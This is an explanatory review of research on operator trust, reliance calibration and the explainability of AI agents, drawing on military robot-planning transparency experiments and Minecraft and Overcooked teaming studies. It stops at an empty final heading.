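# Explanation and operator trust in AI agents, and why neural-network agents are hard to explain

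## Operators, agents, trust and explanation

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as steering a vehicle, rerouting aircraft or rewriting a program. Its operator supervises, approves, corrects or works beside it, and is responsible for the result. The operator often has only seconds to accept or override an action the agent proposes. For example, when an unmanned supply vehicle reaches a crossing in fog and the agent proposes to drive on, the operator has a grey camera picture, a map and a countdown. There is no time to work through the problem from the start, so the operator's decision depends largely on what they already believe about the agent.

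Research on such decisions began with autopilots, process controllers and alarms, and work on AI agents still uses its vocabulary, as *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* does. Coding agents have since made the problem an everyday one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in February 2026 that its staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, among users in general, newcomers let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. These figures show that people are handing over more work, but not whether they step in at the right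 moments.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the agent's choice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator can trust an autopilot completely and still fly by hand because engaging it would take too long. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, although the system copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Such people will override a good agent even if they judge the agent accurately. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a count of what operators do when the agent is right and when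 it is wrong.

Operators can rely on an agent too much or too little. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Over-reliance means accepting the agent when it is wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting the agent when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

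Parasuraman and Riley attribute a good deal of disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the alarming condition is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault is present in 100 hours out of 100,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy hours. It will sound correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to about ten false alarms for every real one, but will ignore the real ones too.

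Calibrated trust is high where the agent is right and low where it is wrong. Lee and See divide this into "calibration", the match between trust and capability; "resolution", how finely trust follows differences in capability; and "specificity", whether trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment and situation, instead of to the system as a whole. Without specificity, an operator whose trust matches the agent's average record may still not know which of today's proposals to refuse.

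### Clear weather and fog

For example, suppose the supply vehicle's agent picks the right action 95% of the time in clear weather, which makes up 80% of cases, and 40% of the time in fog, which makes up the other 20%. Suppose also that the operator, deciding alone, is right 75% of the time in both conditions.

| What the operator does | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
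| Never accepts the agent's choice | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always accepts it | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Accepts four proposals in five, at random | 91% | 47% | 82% |
| Accepts only in clear weather | 95% | 75% | 91% |
| Accepts only in fog | 75% | 40% | 68% |

The overall figures weight each kind of weather by its frequency. For example, always accepting gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. An operator who accepts proposals only in clear weather and one who accepts four in five at random both rely on the agent 80% of the time, but their results differ by almost nine percentage points. An operator who has exactly the wrong idea of the agent and accepts only in fog would get better results with the agent switched off.

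An operator does best by accepting whenever the agent is more likely than the operator to be right, given what the operator can see at that moment. Weather is a crude guide to when that is, but knowing about the fog alone raises the team from 84% under blind acceptance to 91%. The team would reach 96% if the operator could spot every individual error of the agent and the operator's own mistakes were independent of the agent's. This arithmetic supports Lee and See's advice to designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

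In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, imagines an operator who learns that her machine teammate is 90% accurate across all tests. In poor visibility, however, it may fail every time. If it does, and all its failures happen in those conditions, then poor visibility made up a tenth of the tests, and the 90% figure holds only for that mix of weather. On a coast with fog every second day, the same machine would be right half the time.

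The operator in both examples lacks a good mental model, a working picture of how the agent behaves that is accurate enough to predict it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier work in which more accurate views of AI agents tended to go with better team performance. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) focus on the part of the mental model that bears directly on whether to accept or override the AI. They call it the error boundary, which separates the inputs on which the AI is right from those on which it is wrong.

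Their experiments used a game in which objects passed along a simulated assembly line and an AI named Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The player could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin's chance of being right exceeded 80%. The researchers generated the definition of a defect at random, so players could not become good at judging the objects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

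On average, players learned Marvin's pattern of failures. In one run, Marvin failed on every small circle. The player first learned that Marvin failed on small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and recognized the whole pattern after about round 45. Teams scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features (such as red squares) than on two such combinations (such as red squares and small circles). Randomness made the pattern even harder to learn. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, the share of players choosing the best action stayed near 50% and barely rose with practice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate AI systems can produce teams of different quality.

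The study was small and artificial, with 25 online workers per condition. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, and players got feedback after every decision, which few real operators get. The sizes of the effects will not carry over to a control room, but their direction probably will, because it fits older findings on industrial automation collected by Lee and See. In those findings, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Little research has directly compared how different patterns of AI error affect teams, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted as recently as July 2026.

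### How an explanation can help, and how it can merely persuade

An explanation could improve reliance by improving the operator's mental model of the agent. Suppose the operator learns that the supply vehicle depends on radar in fog. Knowing that this radar misses low obstacles, the operator expects bad proposals in fog and starts to refuse them, and the team moves from 84% towards 91%. The explanation improves the result only if it changes the operator's mental model, the change helps the operator predict failures, and the operator acts on those predictions.

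There is some evidence for the later steps. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), researchers cut the accuracy of an AI's trajectory assessments from 100% to 60%, so an ideal partner would have agreed with the AI only when it was right, 60% of the time. People who received information about the surrounding conditions understood the AI's limits better, which helped them decide when to agree with it. That information described the situation and did not explain the AI's reasons. Likewise, an operator in the fog example could reach 91% without an explanation, using a printed card that gives the agent's record in each kind of weather, and Lee and See recommend showing how past performance depends on the situation. An explanation is worth adding when it does more than the card, for instance by warning of a condition for which nobody has kept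 a record.

Time is another limit, because people can rarely absorb a long explanation under high workload. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military human–AI teams, separates explanation, which looks back at the reasons for an action, from "display transparency", a real-time view of what the system is doing. In the broad sense, transparency means showing the operator an agent's goals, plans, reasons, expected results or uncertainty. The committee thinks that in fast-moving operations explanations will mostly improve the operator's mental model for future use, while decisions in the moment will depend on the display. The operator at the foggy crossing would therefore probably need the explanation the day before, or in the debriefing afterwards.

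An explanation can also win acceptance by persuading people without helping them understand. The National Academies report warns that explanations can raise trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they give no meaningful new information. It explains this using Lee and See's account of how trust forms. People trust what makes them feel safe and what resembles a source they already know, so they can trust an explanation that sounds like a pilot as they would trust a pilot, whatever its content. Trust can also grow from following the actual reasoning, but that takes time and may be too demanding for the listener. Lee and See report that presentation alone can also increase trust and reliance. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures.

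Persuasion is hard to tell from help because it sometimes produces the same improvement. A persuasive explanation with no content could turn an operator who never accepts the agent's choice into one who always does, raising the team's performance from 75% to 84%. If the same explanation had that effect on an operator who had been refusing proposals only in fog, the team's performance would fall from 91% to 84%. An experiment that recruited mostly distrustful operators would therefore show an improvement.

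This complicates a common argument for explainable agents. In the Brookings piece, Motley argues that operators who do not understand a machine's decisions will probably trust it less, and will then delay decisions and lose the speed the machine was supposed to bring. She may well be right about the delay. It is a waste in clear weather, but it may be the most useful thing the operator contributes in fog.

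### A written rule and a small network

All of this assumes that there is an explanation to give. Whether there is depends on how the agent stores its policy, the rule, written or learned, by which it turns what it observes into an action. For the supply vehicle, an engineer might write the policy in two lines:

> If visibility is under 200 metres and the radar reports an obstacle, stop.
> Otherwise, drive on.

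(In good visibility the vehicle can steer round obstacles by camera.) A neural network can make the same choice. A network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. It takes numbers as inputs, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds the results and passes them on through intermediate units, whose values are called activations, until it produces a score for an action. In this invented network, *f* is 1 in fog and 0 otherwise, and *r* is 1 when the radar reports an obstacle and 0 otherwise:

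- first unit = the larger of 0 and 1.3*f* + 0.9*r* − 0.7
- second unit = the larger of 0 and −0.8*f* + 1.1*r* + 0.4
- stop score = 1.2 × first unit − 0.6 × second unit − 0.9

The vehicle stops if the stop score is above zero. There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can check that the network always agrees with the written rule:

| Fog | Obstacle reported | First unit | Second unit | Stop score | Action |
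|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.4 | −1.14 | drive on |
| yes | no | 0.6 | 0 | −0.18 | drive on |
| no | yes | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.56 | drive on |
| yes | yes | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.48 | stop |

The operator can read the condition for stopping directly from the written rule. The network contains nine numbers, all open to inspection, but none of them represents "fog and an obstacle". Neither unit represents fog or an obstacle alone, since both respond to a mixture of the two. Studying one input at a time does not help much, because the effect of an obstacle report depends on the weather. The report lowers the stop score from −1.14 to −1.56 in clear weather and raises it from −0.18 to 0.48 in fog. The network lacks a translation into the operator's terms, but nothing in it is hidden, even though people often call networks "black boxes".

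Here the table supplies the translation, but such a table quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With 30 yes-or-no inputs it would need more than a billion rows, and a real agent may take in a camera image with many thousands of values. Someone chose the weights in this example, whereas training sets a real agent's weights. This is often done through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the weights to earn more of a numerical reward. In its basic form, this process does not favour weights that a person can read. An agent built on a language model uses the same kind of network on a far larger scale. The network takes in text and outputs scores for the next piece of text, and surrounding software turns that text into actions.

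A native explanation comes directly from the structure that chose the action. For example, when the two-line policy stops the vehicle, the display can show the line that applied. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, did this on a larger scale by showing a trace of the rules it had used. According to the National Academies report, such traces improved trust and insight but often gave people more information than they wanted, in terms they did not always understand.

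A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the agent has chosen the action. A trained network usually has no line to display, so a second program or a person has to construct an account of what the network did. The four-row table is a complete post-hoc explanation of the small network. A caption on the operator's screen reading "Stopped: low visibility" would also be a post-hoc explanation.

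A faithful explanation gives the real cause of an action, while an unfaithful one may only sound plausible. The caption is unfaithful. Suppose the vehicle has stopped in fog with an obstacle ahead. Low visibility was part of the cause, and the operator can see the fog, so the caption seems right. But without the obstacle, the stop score drops to −0.18 and the vehicle drives on through the fog. An operator who believed the caption would have expected it to stop, so the caption has made their mental model worse. Good outcomes can hide the same error. Motley imagines a vision system that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building happens to contain enemy combatants too. The mission succeeds, and the operators may never learn that the system failed.

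Even a faithful explanation is not enough for an operator to rely on an agent appropriately. The two-line rule explains every stop perfectly, but an operator could recite it without knowing that the radar misses low obstacles in fog. Bansal and colleagues note more generally that some explanations describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail.

One response is to avoid networks and use only policies that people can read, but this can reduce performance. Motley describes a trade-off in which more complex models tend to be more accurate and harder to explain, and the gains can come from choices that people would reject. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, onlookers took its 37th move in one game for a mistake, but the move turned out to be decisive. An operator able to override it might well have done so. Lee and See nevertheless expect that in some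 circumstances a simpler, less capable system will be the better choice, because people can rely on it appropriately. In the fog example, if the operator can see no pattern in the network's failures, the best course is to accept all its choices, which gives 84% accuracy. A readable agent that is right only 92% of the time in clear weather and 35% in fog would score under 81% alone, but an operator who knew to take over in fog would raise the team's accuracy to nearly 89%. If the network were right 97% of the time in all weathers, the operator would do best to accept its choices without understanding them.

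## Military robot planning: does showing an agent's reasons help its operator?

The US Army has studied this question with agents that plan routes and missions for unmanned vehicles. One operator may have to supervise several vehicles at once and so can give each plan little attention. The agent may also lack information the operator has. In 2014, researchers at the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed a model of what the operator's screen should show. Most of the experiments below tested versions of this model.

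### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, build on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person's current knowledge of a changing environment. In that account, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and then project what will happen next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model turns these stages into three levels of information about an agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty. Some later experiments added the uncertainty information separately to test whether it helped.

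Suppose a sensor detects movement at a bridge outside a military base. The agent can send a drone or a slower ground robot, and it recommends the robot.

| Information | What the operator's screen shows |
|---|---|
| Level 1: actions and plans | Send the ground robot to the bridge by the river road. Robot ready, fuel at 80%. |
| Level 2: reasoning | Fog at the bridge. The drone's camera cannot see through fog. The robot has radar. |
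| Level 3: predicted outcomes | Arrival in 14 minutes. 85% chance of finding whatever moved. |
| Uncertainty | The fog report is 50 minutes old. |

If the operator hears over the radio that the fog has lifted, level 1 alone doesn't show that this affects the choice of vehicle. Level 2 does, by giving fog as the agent's reason for choosing the robot. With the fog gone, the drone could reach the bridge in four minutes. Level 3 would not reveal the problem, since the forecast for the robot is still correct. The line about uncertainty might prompt even an operator who hadn't heard the news to ask for a newer report.

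As the example shows, reasons could improve an operator's decisions mainly by helping the operator spot mismatches between what the agent took into account and what the operator knows. A later review of the Army's work, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes an agent whose plan depends on three constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. Unless the display lists the constraints, the operator may never notice that the plan could be better.

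Endsley's stages build on one another, but an operator does not always need all three SAT levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough for an operator in a hurry. The display can also use graphics instead of text. In one design they describe, vehicles appear larger the sooner they can arrive and fainter the less suited they are to the task, so the operator can quickly see why the agent did not choose the nearest one.

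The model is meant to help operators calibrate their trust in an agent. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also point out that an operator who overrides a wrong plan may replace it with another wrong one. The experiments with a planning agent provide little evidence about that danger, because an operator who rejected the agent's first plan had only one other plan to choose.

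### Choosing between two plans

IMPACT, a project funded by the US Department of Defense, aimed to let one operator direct many unmanned vehicles of different kinds. The operator chose a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre, and a software agent worked out which vehicles to send and by which routes. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested how much of the agent's reasoning the operator's display should include.

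The participants were college students who played the operator. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Before the mission, participants watched the vehicles' positions and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered to the task. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three out of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. As in the bridge example, participants had to notice when something the agent had left out changed the answer.

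The simplest display showed only the plan. A second added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. A third also showed what was uncertain, with text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", and made the affected wedge and vehicle icon transparent.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reports that participants accepted correct recommendations 87% of the time when the agent showed its reasons. That is 11 points higher than when it showed only its plan, which implies a plan-only rate of about 76%. When the agent also showed its uncertainty, the rate was 89%, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

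These figures measure only how often participants accepted correct recommendations, so an operator who accepted every top recommendation would score 100% and still choose the wrong plan in three missions out of eight. The 2018 review reports that participants performed best with the fullest display and that their trust was best calibrated, meaning they accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. Since correct acceptance hardly changed between the second display and the third, any gain at that step must have come mostly from rejecting wrong plans. If so, the reasons helped participants accept good plans, and the warnings about uncertainty helped them reject bad ones.

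The extra information did not measurably increase workload or response time. Trust did increase, but accounts differ on when. Mercado and colleagues say it rose with the level of transparency, while Bhaskara says it rose only once the display included uncertainty. The 2018 review suggests that showing uncertainty leads operators to trust the agent's ability to recognize its own limits, which is useful if the warnings appear in the missions that warrant them.

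Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. Their simplest display already included the agent's reasons, a second added predicted outcomes, and a third also added uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond. They trusted the agent's ability to analyse information more when the display showed more. According to Bhaskara, however, they found the system less usable once it included uncertainty, and an early report of the study left out the statistics behind its performance results. Because every participant saw the agent's reasons, the experiment cannot confirm that reasons help, and can only test the effect of adding predicted outcomes and uncertainty to them.

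Other work has found larger drawbacks. In a study by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the 2018 review, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload. An operator with half a minute to spare might accept those drawbacks, but for the operator at the foggy crossing, with a countdown running, the delay could cancel the benefit.

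### Does the operator understand the agent better?

The IMPACT experiments counted decisions, but a third Army project came closer to testing operators' mental models directly. The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and decides whether to go on, take a detour or seek cover. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while tracking the robot on a display, and answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

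Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time, and the third added predictions, including how much fuel or time the action would use. The fourth also showed how uncertain the information was.

People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when they saw its predictions as well as its motives than when they saw only its motives. Perhaps a robot's detour is easier to understand when the screen also shows the detour's expected consequences. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display did not further improve understanding or trust, and workload was the same across displays.

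This result supports the first step in the argument for explanations, that they improve the operator's mental model. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, because the participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's choices. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would have used their better understanding to stop the robot at the right moment.

### RoboLeader and the foggy route

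RoboLeader is an agent that directs a team of robots toward goals set by one human operator. In earlier experiments, it reduced the operator's workload, but operators could become complacent when it did more of the work itself. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether operators would be less complacent if RoboLeader gave its reasons.

Participants supervised a convoy of a manned ground vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone while watching for threats and answering messages. Icons on a map marked possible events along the convoy's route, and messages from a commander confirmed whether there was activity on it. RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route, and some of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers assigned each participant one of three kinds of message. In the first experiment, participants had no information of their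 own about the alternative route.

| What RoboLeader's message contained | Decisions in the first experiment | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation to change route | More complacent, less accurate | Higher |
| The recommendation and a reason, such as dense fog | Less complacent, more accurate | Lower |
| The recommendation, the reason and the time of the report, such as one hour ago | More complacent, less accurate | Higher |

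"Complacent" here mostly means accepting wrong recommendations. A two-word reason therefore helped without increasing reported workload, but adding one more fact removed the benefit. The participants who decided best also reported the least trust, so a designer who judged the three messages by a trust questionnaire would have picked one of the two worse ones.

The reason probably helped because participants could check it. Someone who read "Dense Fog" could compare it with the map and the commander's latest message. In the bridge example, the time of a report might help because the operator could ask for a newer one. Here, the convoy had to keep moving, and an hour-old report did not settle whether there was still fog. Wright and colleagues think that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. An analysis of eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*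 (2017), by Wright, Chen and colleagues, suggests a somewhat different explanation, that participants who saw no reasons were probably complacent, whereas those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. Complacent operators would need a prompt to check the agent's advice, while overwhelmed operators would need less to read.

In the second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency, possibly because the map now provided much of the information that the reasons had provided before. The outcome depended more on the person. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed little tendency towards complacency did better than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. Overall, the reasons appeared to harm complacency-prone participants more than they helped anyone else. An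 average over all operators would hide this difference, which matters because a control room cannot select its staff to suit the display.

The benefit in the first experiment may also be small. Bhaskara looked at an earlier report on RoboLeader that combined correct acceptances and correct rejections, and found that accuracy was only marginally higher with a reason than without one. She found five studies that had varied an agent's transparency in this way, most of them from the Army research group that proposed the SAT model. She concluded that reasons generally improved performance, but that it was unclear from the findings how much information to add to them, or what type.

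More information did not always help. Showing uncertainty improved decisions in the IMPACT experiments but did not improve understanding of the robotic mule, and showing the age of a report did harm in the convoy. This may be because the displays left operators different amounts to work out. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows which factor is in doubt and can ask whether speed matters in this mission, while one who reads "One hour ago" must first estimate how quickly fog clears. In a study by Rovira and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, the display showed reliability directly by colouring each source of information green, yellow or red. Under heavy demands, people with this aid lost less performance than people without it.

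Probabilities are almost as hard to use as a time stamp. Chen and colleagues note that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend ranges or pictures over bare numbers, along with training in how to read them. In the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, Wright says that earlier studies suggest the value of transparency depends on context, and that researchers still need to learn which tasks require a deeper understanding of an agent's reasoning.

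### Where the reasons came from

All these displays gave reasons in plain terms such as fog, speed and fuel. In the IMPACT experiments, the agent was a simulation that the researchers could quickly reconfigure to show more or less. They decided how often its top recommendation would be wrong, and in effect they wrote both its choices and its reasons. In the convoy experiments, the researchers chose which messages each group would read as the experimental treatment. Neither set required anyone to extract a reason from a system that had made its own decision.

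The robotic mule's design comes closer to doing so. Its planning software works with explicit goals, actions and events, and passes them to the component that runs the display. If the software ranks saving time above saving fuel, the screen can show that ranking. This is a native explanation, like displaying the line of a written rule that stopped the supply vehicle.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) took explanations from a robot's own decision model. Such a model estimates what is true and how well each action would turn out, then selects the action with the highest expected reward. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020) write in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* that the study annotated the robot's decisions with measures such as the probability of success or the expected reward of the chosen action.

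The bridge example can show how this produces an explanation. Suppose that finding the intruder is worth 100 points. The robot succeeds 85% of the time in any weather, and its slowness costs 15 points, so its expected reward is 85 − 15 = 70. The drone succeeds 95% of the time in clear air and 30% of the time in fog, and costs 5 points. If *p* is the probability of fog, the drone's expected reward is

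100 × (0.95 − 0.65*p*) − 5 = 90 − 65*p*.

At a 90% chance of fog, the drone scores 31.5 and the agent sends the robot. At a 10% chance, the drone scores 83.5 and the agent sends the drone. The agent switches to the drone when the chance of fog falls below about 31%. A program can turn these numbers into an explanation, such as "Sending the robot because fog is 90% likely", so nobody has to write one for each case. The explanation is faithful because the agent used the same numbers to choose. It may still be wrong if the fog estimate comes from a faulty sensor, but the operator can see which estimate to check.

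How much such an explanation can improve decisions depends on how often the robot is right. If the robot is always right, the explanation can help only by persuading operators who would otherwise reject its choices. If the robot is right 60% of the time, an operator who accepts every choice is wrong 40% of the time, and an explanation that exposes the robot's bad estimates could prevent many of those errors by lowering the operator's trust when the robot is wrong.

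A decision model like this one can show its reasons because its designers built it from quantities that people recognize. Lewis and colleagues say the same of rule-based systems and decision trees, but they say even designers struggle to understand the inner logic of policies that neural networks learn through reinforcement learning. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), an Army report co-written by a lead author of the SAT model, acknowledges that deep learning may need an extra layer of processing to make its results transparent. It also notes that the SAT experiments tested static decisions, each separate from the one before, whereas a real mission keeps changing.

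The experiments therefore show how readable, true reasons can help an operator. They do not test whether a trained network could supply such reasons, because no condition gave operators a reason that differed from the agent's real one. Suppose a network had chosen the ground robot because the drone's battery was low, but the extra layer produced the caption "Fog at the bridge". An operator who then heard that the fog had lifted would compare the reason with the latest information, as the IMPACT participants did well, and send the drone, which might run out of power before it reached the bridge.

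## Building in Minecraft: explanations and the performance of a human–agent team

In most of the Army's experiments, operators read the agent's reasons and then decided what to do about its plan. Someone who works alongside an agent often has a task of their own, and reading explanations takes time away from it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations are worth that time in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. Their agent could also show more than the Army's displays did, because it could display its full current policy.

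### A house, a chest and two decision trees

The player and the agent had to complete a four-level house of 89 pieces, including planks, stone, stairs and doors, as quickly as possible. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and craft some items, but it could not build. The player could do all of this, and so had to work out what to leave to the agent. They shared materials through a chest. The player could not give the agent orders but could see its view in a corner of the screen.

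The agent's policy consisted of decision trees, which are branching questions that lead to an answer. The agent used one tree to infer what the player was doing, such as building or chopping, and another to choose its own next action based on that inference. Each tree led to one of four outcomes after at most two questions. For example, a tree might check whether the chest held more than ten pieces of wood, then whether the player was mining stone, and end at "chop birch wood". The researchers wrote the trees by hand, with a different action tree for each of the build's five phases. Because these trees were the agent's policy, an explanation taken from them was native and faithful.

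The experiments compared three displays:

- no explanation
- a status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", taken from the end of the tree
- the whole tree, with the path that led to the current action highlighted

The status phrase showed the player what the agent was doing. The tree also showed why and what would make the agent do something else.

### What people learned by watching

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with multiple-choice questions based on Endsley's three stages of situation awareness. Some questions were about the present, such as how much wood was in the chest. Others were about how the agent made decisions, such as whether it took account of the player's crafting. The rest were about what the agent would do next, or what would have to change for it to mine cobblestone.

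Explanations did not improve people's knowledge of what was currently happening, probably because people could already see both players' views. Both kinds of explanation improved people's understanding of how the agent made decisions, the tree more than the phrase. Only the tree made people significantly better at predicting the agent's behavior, compared with no explanation. This is stronger evidence of a better mental model than the result on understanding, which partly reflects memory because the tree listed facts that some of the questions covered.

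### Novices gained and experts lost

The second experiment measured how quickly 30 people could build the house. They were aged 18 to 23, and all had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each person built the house alone, then three more times with the agent, once with each of the three displays, in random order. The researchers told participants that they would work with three different agents, although the agent's policy was always the same. For half the participants, the explanations covered only the agent's choice of action. The other half also saw the agent's guess about what the participant was doing.

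The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 faster "experts" and 13 slower "novices". Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation. With the tree, they were no faster than with no explanation, and slower than with the phrase. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and those who also saw the agent's guess about them took longer than those who did not.

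Paleja and colleagues report these differences as statistical tests and a chart of relative build times, but don't give the average difference in minutes. A rough calculation from the tests suggests that the choice of display accounted for about 30% of the variation among each novice's three builds. For experts, whether they had an explanation accounted for about 12%. Samples this small tend to exaggerate such percentages.

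Both experts and novices rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its tree, although the tree did not help either group build faster. Participants who saw only the agent's choice of action also trusted it more with the tree than with no explanation. As in the RoboLeader experiment, a designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the wrong display.

### Reading while acting

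Paleja and colleagues suggest that explanations slowed the experts by taking up more attention than their usefulness justified. The researchers had adjusted the agent in a pilot study to make it highly cooperative, so an experienced player could probably guess most of what it would do. Such a player learned little from the explanation but still had to read it.

Suppose that over a whole build, reading the status phrase takes a player one minute and reading the tree takes four. A novice who would otherwise waste six minutes fetching things the agent is already fetching might avoid three of those minutes with the phrase and four with the tree. The phrase then saves the novice two minutes overall, and the tree saves nothing. An expert who would have wasted only half a minute loses time with either.

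The experts slowed down further when they had more to read, which fits this account, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants' answers to a workload questionnaire did not differ between the displays. The researchers also divided the participants after seeing their solo build times, so the split between novices and experts is more tentative than a planned one would be. The "experts" were experts in Minecraft and had no more experience with this agent than the novices did.

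Even so, the experiments give a reason to separate learning about an agent from working with it. The tree helped people predict the agent when they were only watching, but it did not speed up people who were building. An operator under time pressure would probably do better to study the policy beforehand and see only a short status message during the task. Experienced operators should perhaps be able to turn off even that message. This agrees with the National Academies committee's view that explanations in fast operations mostly help with future decisions.

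The advice applies best to agents that are nearly always helpful. The Minecraft agent made no proposals for the player to reject, and reading its explanations did no harm except to slow the build. At the foggy crossing, an operator who spends three seconds reading might prevent a collision, but those seconds would count as a loss if only speed were measured.

### Agents that learned their policies

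Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, object that a hand-written policy avoids the main difficulty, which is explaining a learned policy. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. Their agent's "manager" policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chose one of twelve subtasks, such as placing an onion in a pot. "Worker" policies then chose the movements. The agent announced its current subtask in text or speech, at most once every six seconds.

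These messages were faithful, because the subtask did direct the agent's movements, but incomplete, because they gave no reason for the manager's choice. Among 38 participants, mostly experienced gamers, those who received messages averaged 114 points and those who did not averaged 125. Participants with messages improved faster from one session to the next. Either difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect any but large effects.

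Speech had a clearer effect on how participants felt about the agent. They rated their bond with it at 3.2 out of 7 when it spoke, 4.3 when it used text and 4.7 when it was silent. Fernandes and Sardinha think this is because the manager chose a subtask again at every step of the game and could drop one just after announcing it. An accurate announcement could therefore be a poor guide to what the agent did next. One participant in the text group noticed the agent announcing one thing and then doing another.

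*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a later study also led by Paleja, used reinforcement learning to produce the decision trees. Fifty people played Overcooked, ten in each condition. Those who were shown the agent's tree studied it between rounds, so they did not have to read it while playing. They still scored no better than people who played with the same agent and never saw its tree.

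The attention that explanations take up cannot account for that result. The trained trees had only two or three endings, so players may have learned as much by watching the agent. Knowing about a teammate's bad habit may also be of little use to players who can't change it. In one of the two kitchens, participants who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it. A neural-network teammate scored higher than the agents whose trees stayed fixed, but it had also performed better in simulation before anyone played with it. Its advantage therefore reflects the difficulty of training good trees as well as any effect of readability.

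### Three comparisons

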